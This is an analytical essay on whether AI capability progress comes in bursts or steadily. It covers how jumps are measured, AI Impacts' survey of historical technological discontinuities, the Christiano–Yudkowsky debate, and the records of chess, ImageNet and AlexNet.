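# Whether AI progress is bursty or steady

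## What counts as a burst, and how its size is measured

Researchers agree that artificial intelligence (AI) has become much more capable, but disagree about whether it has improved in bursts or steadily. Some think that a new idea produces a leap in performance, followed by a quieter stretch. Others think that many small improvements and ever larger computers add up to a steady trend, which a forecaster can extend with some confidence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the history of AI as alternating between surprising breakthroughs and droughts, but thought that progress had become easier to predict now that researchers can estimate what a given investment will achieve.

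The dispute matters because steady growth gives warning. If a slightly weaker system comes before a dangerous one, developers and governments face a small version of a problem before the large one. A burst may skip that stage. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an analysis of how AI might speed up AI research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

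Progress can be fast without being sudden, because a curve can climb steeply without a break. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reserves "discontinuous" for a jump in capability or in its rate of change. It argues that if progress is continuous, serious problems would appear before the fastest phase begins, though it grants that they might appear only shortly before.

### Jumps and changes of speed

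A burst, or jump, is an advance that puts a measure well above the value its earlier trend predicted for that date. If growth then continues at the old rate, the jump was a level shift. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth, and it can come with a jump or without one. Suppose that some measure of performance has been rising by 2 points a year:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
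| Steady trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Slope change, no jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Jump with slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Stall and recovery | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 20 |

The level shift puts the measure 8 points above the old trend in year 4, and the gap stays that size. The slope change puts it only 2 points above the old trend in year 4, but that gap grows every year. By year 7 the two gaps are equal, and after that the slope change produces the larger one. Slope changes therefore matter more than level shifts in forecasts that look a decade ahead.

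A level shift and a jump with a slope change are hard to tell apart when it would be most useful to do so. Both stand at 24 in year 4, and only later years separate them. In the last row, the gain of 6 points in a single year does not count as a burst, despite its size, because it only brings the measure back to where the trend would have put it.

### Years of progress

A jump of 8 points means little until one knows how fast the measure usually moves. AI Impacts, a research project that has searched the history of technology for sudden advances, converts jumps into time:

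years of progress = (observed value − trend value) ÷ earlier yearly rate

For the level shift in the table, this gives (24 − 16) ÷ 2 = 4 years, so the advance arrived four years early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a larger example, in which a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now 800. On trend, it would be 610, so the excess is 190, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. The project notes jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years large.

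Most of the judgement in applying the formula goes into estimating the earlier rate. AI Impacts uses at least two earlier data points, assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly follow another pattern, and takes the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen stretch. It keeps the old trend after one surprising point, but after two in a row it switches to a new, faster trend and measures later points against that. It also considers whether the old trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be surprising, since a point that misses a line through scattered data is weak evidence of a burst.

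Because the jump is divided by the earlier rate of progress, the same jump counts as a larger burst when earlier progress was slower. The same 8 points would equal 80 years of progress on a measure that had been rising by 0.1 points a year. Measures of AI tend to rise quickly, so an advance that the whole field talks about may equal only months of progress at the earlier rate, and a threshold of ten years would exclude nearly everything of interest.

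For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, the size of a burst has to be calculated with logarithms. Suppose a measure reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, then 32 in the fifth. A doubling trend predicts 16 for that year, so the new value is one doubling, or one year, ahead. A straight line through the first and fourth values rises by about 2.3 a year and predicts 10.3, which would put the new value about nine years ahead.

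### Inputs, methods and measured capability

People who argue about whether AI progress is smooth often mean different things by progress. They may mean the inputs (chiefly researchers and computing power), the methods, or capability as measured by tests. Any of these can be smooth while another is bursty. For example, computing power might grow evenly while good ideas come in clumps. The ideas might also be abrupt individually but smooth in total. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that most technologies combine many small innovations, each of which goes quickly from not working to working, and that their sum looks continuous. Better methods may not raise capability at all if models are close to some ceiling, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues allow for in their equations.

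Effective compute puts inputs and methods into one number. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that gives the same performance for less compute; Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. Write T for training compute and A for the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress, and effective compute is their product:

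E = A × T, and so log E = log A + log T

On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute is the sum of growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which considered how much computation it would have taken to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 methods. It estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown by a factor of 7.5 million in those six years.

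When effective compute is already growing quickly, a single discovery has to be very large to stand out. As an invented example, suppose training compute quadruples every year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, which is about 3.6 doublings, 2 from compute and 1.6 from algorithms. A new method that halves the compute a model needs adds one doubling, equal to a little over three months of growth at that rate. Even a tenfold reduction would equal only about eleven months.

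The product rule simplifies by treating an algorithmic gain as the same multiple at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a log scale, to changes whose benefit depends on how much compute a model uses. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A represents algorithms and T represents compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If A jumps to 40, capability stays at 100 because there is not enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400, compared with 200 under the old algorithms. In this example, a burst in algorithms makes capability grow faster over the years in which compute catches up, rather than all at once.

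*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adds that algorithmic progress may make existing capabilities cheaper faster than it reaches new ones, a difference that effective compute cannot capture. It still treats effective compute as a useful abstraction. That seems right for long-run trends, but the caveat matters more when measuring the size of a particular advance.

### Two measures of capability

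Capability has no obvious unit, so two measures are used in its place. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy, and the index links old ones to new ones through models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single value therefore means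 nothing alone, but Epoch AI holds that differences between models and changes in the slope of the scores over time are meaningful.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, then fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds where that curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they manage, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon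 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours, the range the strongest models have reached, are unreliable with its current tasks.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 between capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, and when the ECI launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. They also tested how soon a change in the index's slope could be detected. In simulations where the speed of progress suddenly doubled, their method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations where nothing had changed.

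### Why the frontier never falls

Most charts of AI progress show the frontier, the best result achieved by any model up to a given date. A disappointing model does not lower the frontier, so a setback can appear only as a flat stretch or as slower growth.

A series that tracks the best thing available now can fall, unlike a series of all-time records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) tracked both the tallest structures ever built and the tallest still standing. Three cathedrals registered as jumps of more than a century of progress in a series of standing structures, even though they were shorter than the all-time record, only because the height of the tallest standing structure had fallen. Similarly, withdrawing the best AI model would hurt its users but would not move the frontier.

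Companies release models at intervals, so the frontier moves in steps even if the research behind it moves evenly. A step counts as a burst only if it lands well above the trend. Published values also sometimes fall because the organizations that measure progress revise their past estimates. Epoch AI refits its whole index as new results come in, and METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026.

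### The problem of scale

The nine-year burst above that shrank to one year is a small example of a general difficulty. An imaginary model family can illustrate it. The family improves by exactly one unit a year on some underlying index, and its time horizon doubles with each unit. It is tested on a benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 2.

| Year | Index | Time horizon (minutes) | Benchmark score |
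|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 98% |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 100% |

The columns describe the same models, but the index plots as a straight line and the time horizon as a curve that bends upward. Someone who saw only the benchmark would report no progress at first, a burst around year 3, and then a plateau.

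The choice of scale also changes how real data look. CSET cites estimates that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, and that $1 billion would raise it to about 80% and $1 trillion to about 90%. The gain per tenfold increase in spending falls from 10 percentage points to 5, then to an average of a little over 3, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. In log-odds, the scale on which the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, the gains are 0.48, 0.29 and 0.27, so they hardly diminish after the first step.

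*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that for most benchmarks no column is the true one, because the designer's choice of tasks sets the spacing of the scale. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, where a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. That gain could mean that the model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required, and the score cannot distinguish the two. The essay is less critical of measures with their own units, such as the time horizon.

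Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that capabilities generally "have no good y-axis". In his view, saying that one advance was bigger than another requires a scale on which a unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. A test score would have to track whatever the test measures, which in turn would have to track the thing people care about. If these links are loose, scores can still be good enough to rank results, but not to measure how far apart they are. For example, a footballer's sprint speed is measured in sound units, but nobody thinks footballing ability rises in proportion to it.

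He then applies this to both measures. The ECI's spacing comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. The time horizon is measured in real minutes, but treating equal numbers of minutes as equal progress gives an odd result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so that single update would count as a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this, but then the spacing comes from the analyst's choice of scale rather than from the minutes themselves.

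A reader commented under *General capability* that the agreement between the ECI and time horizons partly validates both, much as different intelligence tests support one another by correlating. Lewis accepts this. But two measures can rank models the same way, and even match once one is put on a log scale, without either being proportional to capability, so their agreement does not validate the distances between scores.

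I think Lewis is right about "capability" as such, but his objection leaves several kinds of claim intact. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of models. It also doesn't change when a model first passed a given mark, how long a rival took to reach the same mark, or how long the frontier stood still. Comparisons on one fixed scale are also valid, as long as the conclusions are limited to that scale. For example, we can say that the ECI rose faster after some date than before it without having a unit of intelligence, because the claim is only about the ECI.

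Sudden changes also depend less on the choice of scale than long curves do. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a date by the same factor, so an abrupt doubling of speed remains a doubling. A small jump divided by the slope just before it also comes to about the same number of years on any smooth scale. Large jumps and rates averaged over long periods can vary with the scale. All this assumes that the scale itself doesn't change abruptly at the date in question. Lewis suspects that it did in 2024, when new benchmarks heavy in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time as the models trained to be good at them.

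## Sudden advances in the history of other technologies

AI progress has been measured for only a short time, so researchers have studied older technologies to learn how often technologies advance suddenly. AI Impacts spent several years looking for jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives, telegraphs and other technologies, to learn how common large jumps are and which kinds of measures show them.

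The team began with about ninety suggestions of sudden advances, which came from Facebook and Quora, private conversations, a bounty for good examples, and image searches for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). It left about fifty unexamined or unfinished. For the others, it picked specific measures, because an invention can look abrupt on one measure and ordinary on another. For instance, Eli Whitney's cotton gin might have changed how much cotton a worker could clean in a day more than it changed the cost.

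The team called jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and bigger ones large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend, and many jumps did not meet that standard.

### Ten large jumps

The search covered 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the trends. Thirty-nine of the jumps were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. (One event can set a record on several measures, as the Pyramid of Djoser did in three series of building heights.)

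| Event | Date | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
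| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The project's main page lists these ten events and 53 others with "smaller or less robust" jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) divides the 53 into five events that produced moderate, robust jumps and 48 that departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much. Both sources therefore count 63 events in total. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her update and 38 in her summary, and the published percentages use 38.

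Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been widely used. Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, but the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins look like much larger jumps. Neither of the study's AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

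### What made them abrupt

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden advance. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The nuclear bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Explosive power had doubled twice in the earlier thousand years, and the bombs added about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier trend is treated as a straight line instead of an exponential, the jump equals about three million years of progress.

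Grace points to several possible causes of the jump in explosive power for a given weight that came with nuclear weapons. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy from a given mass than any chemical reaction does. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so there was no gradual progression from weak bombs to strong ones. Despite the jump, nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power than conventional ones.

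Superconductors improved suddenly when researchers discovered a new class of material. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, and from 1911 the highest known critical temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and the next year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that 60-kelvin rise would have taken 146 years, close to AI Impacts' figure of 140. Progress was also faster after the jump, with the record rising by about 5.7 kelvin a year, roughly fourteen times the old rate.

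Record building heights, by contrast, stalled after the pyramids. The tallest structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Within about a century, the Egyptians had built a pyramid of 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Someone who extrapolated from the middle of that burst would have overestimated building heights for most of recorded history.

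Aircraft and missiles each caused a jump in the record speed for crossing the Atlantic because their earlier progress didn't count until they could make the whole trip. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the record by a wide margin. This was a burst in crossing speed, but it was fairly predictable for anyone following rocket speeds.

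A few of the jumps seem to reflect unusual priorities more than new knowledge. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds, and lost money for years. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, against a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. Until the 1860s, warship sizes roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. Measured against that trend, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13. No larger ship appeared for about forty years afterward.

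### Whether growth was faster afterwards

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace takes this as a sign that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

It also differs slightly from what a forecaster needs after seeing a jump, because it measures how often a change of speed came with a jump, not how often a jump is followed by a change of speed. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 had at least one that coincided with a change of speed. The odds for any single jump are probably lower, since those 20 trends had 88 jumps between them.

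The rate of progress can also change without much of a jump. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, then rose by 164 a year once jet-propelled cars arrived. Even so, it never got ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. This lasting change is clearer in the data than any jump when the press was invented.

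### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. This cannot be the rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps and chose its cases accordingly. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. It may have missed jumps in some trends because it studied them only over short periods, but its choice of cases probably affects the rate more.

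Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend. They made up 1.4% of new data points on average but 14% of all progress, so a forecaster who ignored them would nearly always be right but would miss a substantial part of the total progress.

AI Impacts found that jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to the product's purpose. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. None of the six measures that approximated a product's main purpose had a large jump. Trends that had stayed consistently linear or exponential were also about half as likely to jump as those that had switched between the two. Both patterns suggest that a broad, well-established measure of AI would have fewer jumps than a narrow benchmark.

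Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He posted the results under a published discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. He judged that 19 of the technologies had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He classed 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which would lower the rate to 8%.

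Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are looser. He mostly read about each technology and judged for himself whether it had jumped, without choosing a measure in advance. He counts radio as a big jump, partly because transistors made sets affordable, while AI Impacts doubts that radio was a jump in the speed of messages. He lists the modern transistor as a possible big jump, but a commenter pointed to data in which the cost of computation kept falling at practically the same rate when it arrived. He includes petroleum because its use rose sharply around 1850. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that few people had been trying to maximise petroleum use, and that a better test would be something like the ability to heat a home.

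Shah nevertheless thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. He put the chance of a huge jump just as AI reaches human level at well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that his whole approach was wrong. His estimate was lower because this event is much more specific, people have worked on AI for decades, and he knew of nothing that should cause such a jump.

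A ten-year threshold is also much harder to meet in a field that moves as fast as AI. Before 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by only about 4 kelvin in ten years. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in the invented example earlier, a ten-year jump would require a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 60 billion. A lack of such jumps in AI would therefore be weak evidence of smooth progress.

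### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made the best-known argument that AI will improve without a great leap. He argues that valuable inventions usually take a lot of work, and that the prospect of a large reward attracts many people to do it. By the time an invention matters, many others have already found the easy improvements, so few big discoveries remain. The Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone because their plane was nearly worthless at first and few people were competing with them. Aircraft became important only after years of improvement, and by then an aircraft industry existed.

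In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that if an AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, a system from years earlier could have done the same in a month, and so would have got there first. He did expect jumps when a large laboratory takes up a problem that only a single programmer had worked on, but he thought they would become harder to achieve once a whole industry was spending billions.

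AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. One worry is that people could copy the first such system onto millions of machines overnight. According to the page, this is true of any software. A new audio player can spread everywhere at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse, so there is no sudden jump. Copying could amplify a jump that had already happened, but it is unlikely to create one.

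### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but denies that its effect is only slightly smaller. Only an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium that almost did. If each round of fission produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it grows. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed.

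Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spaceships, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage and should therefore find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky thinks this explains away the evidence. He argues that a modest change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could master nuclear physics, so there are designs in which a small addition opens up many abilities, whether or not the designer was aiming for them.

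Yudkowsky distrusts claims, made in hindsight, that progress was smooth. Somebody can always point to a precursor or a quantity that was rising steadily, but in his view this would have been little help to people at the time. The intercontinental missile partly supports his view, since rockets improved smoothly but warning time changed abruptly. But it also shows that people can anticipate a jump if they follow the right trend, which his argument tends to understate.

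### What history can settle

Technologies have sometimes made large jumps on measures that matter, which rules out the simplest form of gradualism, in which such jumps never happen. Even a poor prototype can be a large jump. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend for short messages, although it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Ships were still faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

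The record is at best suggestive evidence for Christiano's central claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun fit the claim well because almost nobody else wanted what they offered. The scarcity of jumps in measures of a product's main purpose also fits well. Superconductors fit less well, since physicists had been looking for warmer ones for 75 years before the jump. AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort among the open questions.

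Rob Bensinger, an ally of Yudkowsky, argued in a discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky that base rates are the wrong tool here. In his view, whether some undiscovered algorithm could reason like a scientist on modest hardware is a fact about the world, and the history of bridges has no bearing on it. Shah replied that a base rate is a starting point before one knows the details. Someone told in 1800 that a future bomb would use entirely new physics should have moved a long way from the base rate, he said, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that if "it depends on unknown facts" justifies more than a 5% chance of a revolution, he could not see how to deny the same odds to countless start-ups with plausible stories, most of which achieve little.

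Shah and Karnofsky offer the better starting point. A forecaster who knows only that AI is a heavily funded technology should expect mostly steady progress, with a small chance of a large jump. But Bensinger is right that evidence about AI itself should quickly override this prior, and we cannot learn from history whether AI still lacks a major insight. Nate Soares, another participant, thought much of the disagreement was about whether it does. In Christiano's view, the image-recognition program AlexNet was AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer in 2012, and the field has since been in a long, difficult period of development like the one that led to commercial aviation, while Yudkowsky thinks the equivalent of the first flight hasn't happened yet.

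Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet because Yudkowsky's firmest predictions concern what happens after AI passes some critical point, when nobody may be alive to settle it. Christiano did expect progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew, which can be tested against AI's own record.

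## Chess, image recognition and Go before 2018

The best records of AI performance from before 2018 are for chess, image recognition and Go. Chess programs improved at a nearly constant rate for half a century. Image recognition improved abruptly in 2012, and Go programs did in 2015, but in both cases researchers had also begun to use much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of each jump came from better ideas.

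### Chess ratings and the AI winters

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts their results. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 200-point lead in Elo rating gives a chess player an expected score of about 76%, whether the players are beginners or champions. Beginners are rated about 800 and average players about 1,500. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014.

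| Year | Rating of the best program |
|---|---|
| 1957 | about 800 |
| 1980 | about 2,000 |
| 2006 | 2,902 |
| 2020 | 3,558 |

The 1980 figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how quickly algorithms improve. The others come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The rows are only roughly comparable, and AI Impacts could not find the original source of the 1957 figure.

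Funding for AI research collapsed twice during this period, roughly from 1974 to 1980 and again for some years after 1987. Neither of these "AI winters" visibly slowed progress in computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the 1980s by playing them against one another, and its top rating rose fairly smoothly by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, including during the second winter. There is less evidence about chess progress during the first winter. The analyst L. Stephen Coles calculated that ratings rose by about 40 points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s, and Grace judged progress smooth on the scale of years from the 1960s onward. But a pause of a year or two in the 1970s could easily be missing from such rough data.

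Chess programs may have kept improving through the AI winters because much of their progress came from faster computers, and computers kept getting faster whether or not AI laboratories had funding. Other parts of AI moved much more slowly. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Grace quotes, recalled a 1979 program by a single graduate student that picked out about 40% of the facts in certain newspaper stories. About 35 years later, the best systems picked out around 65%, though Davis warned that the two tests were not comparable. Progress in chess is therefore not proof that the winters did no harm to AI as a whole.

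A steady rise in ratings can still produce a sudden event. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025), and in May 1997 an upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. Those scores imply that the machine gained about 180 rating points on Kasparov in fifteen months, but six-game matches are far too short to measure a rating. On the Swedish list, programs did not pass the best human rating until 2006. The public saw the machine lose and then win, while programs' ratings kept climbing at much the same pace.

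The chess record contains one small burst, a jump in 2008 that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measured as equal to four years of progress. That year the Swedish association moved to computers with faster processors and four times as many cores, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, more than two years of progress at the usual rate. Two other rating lists also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, even though their hardware hadn't changed, so the software had improved as well.

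In 2013, Grace saw almost no progress in chess ratings since the 2008 jump. But by 2020 the top rating was 3,558, close to the 3,602 it would have reached by gaining 50 points a year from 2006, so the jump and the stall after it roughly cancelled out.

### Splitting the gains between hardware and software

Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, though she called the evidence very noisy. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Searching one more move ahead added around 200 points until the program reached a rating of about 2,000, and less after that. Each extra move required roughly six times the speed, so doubling the speed added about 77 points at first.

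For modern programs, Grace found estimates ranging from almost nothing to 60 points per doubling of processor speed. If speed doubles every two years, faster processors would explain 30 of the 50 points gained each year at 60 points per doubling, but only 15 at 30 points per doubling.

The split also depends on the computer used for the comparison, because programmers write for the computers they have. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on a computer of its day, and the experimenter finds how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. If the new program won with 1% of the old hardware, and the old program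 needed 10,000 times the new hardware, the same software progress would count as a hundredfold gain in the first match and a ten-thousandfold gain in the second.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which covers chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, found that designers had spent more to increase computing power faster than hardware improved.

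Grace's other domains were logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Across the six, better algorithms had contributed between half as much as hardware and an equal amount, and most improvement was incremental. (For recent AI systems, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several times over each year, with great uncertainty.)

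A fairly steady average can hide large jumps on individual problems. In satisfiability competitions, programs became 5–15% faster each year on average, but the gains varied enormously from problem to problem. One problem in a researcher's collection of older results took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, though he had picked his examples to show fast progress, so they are not typical.

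### AlexNet

In machine learning, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, except on some vision tasks where progress had recently sped up. It sped up mainly because of AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Programs in this annual competition had five guesses at the label for each photograph, and made an error if none was right. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, while every other team in 2012 got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

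AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three years of progress when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

All three numbers depend on a trend with only two data points. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in one year, so a straight line predicted 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet beat that by 7 points, or about three years of progress. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one point higher, the earlier improvement would have been only 1.4 points a year, and AlexNet's jump would have equalled more than six years of progress. If it had been one point lower, the jump would have equalled about a year and a half. Luck, or the entry of one good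 team, could easily move a winning score by a point.

AlexNet could hardly have reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To be ten years ahead of schedule, it would have needed an error rate below zero on the straight-line trend, about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale, or about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. AI Impacts describes the shape of the earlier curve as "entirely ambiguous". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in an email that Grace quotes that the result had stunned the entire computer vision community.

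LeCun credited the jump mainly to engineering. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design he had worked on for many years, and its creators had written very efficient code for graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. They could train a model in about a week on a single machine, and spent eight months trying variations. LeCun had some reason to stress the age of the method, since it was his own. Still, his account suggests that the ideas existed before there was enough computing power and data to use them well, and that performance jumped when a team combined all three.

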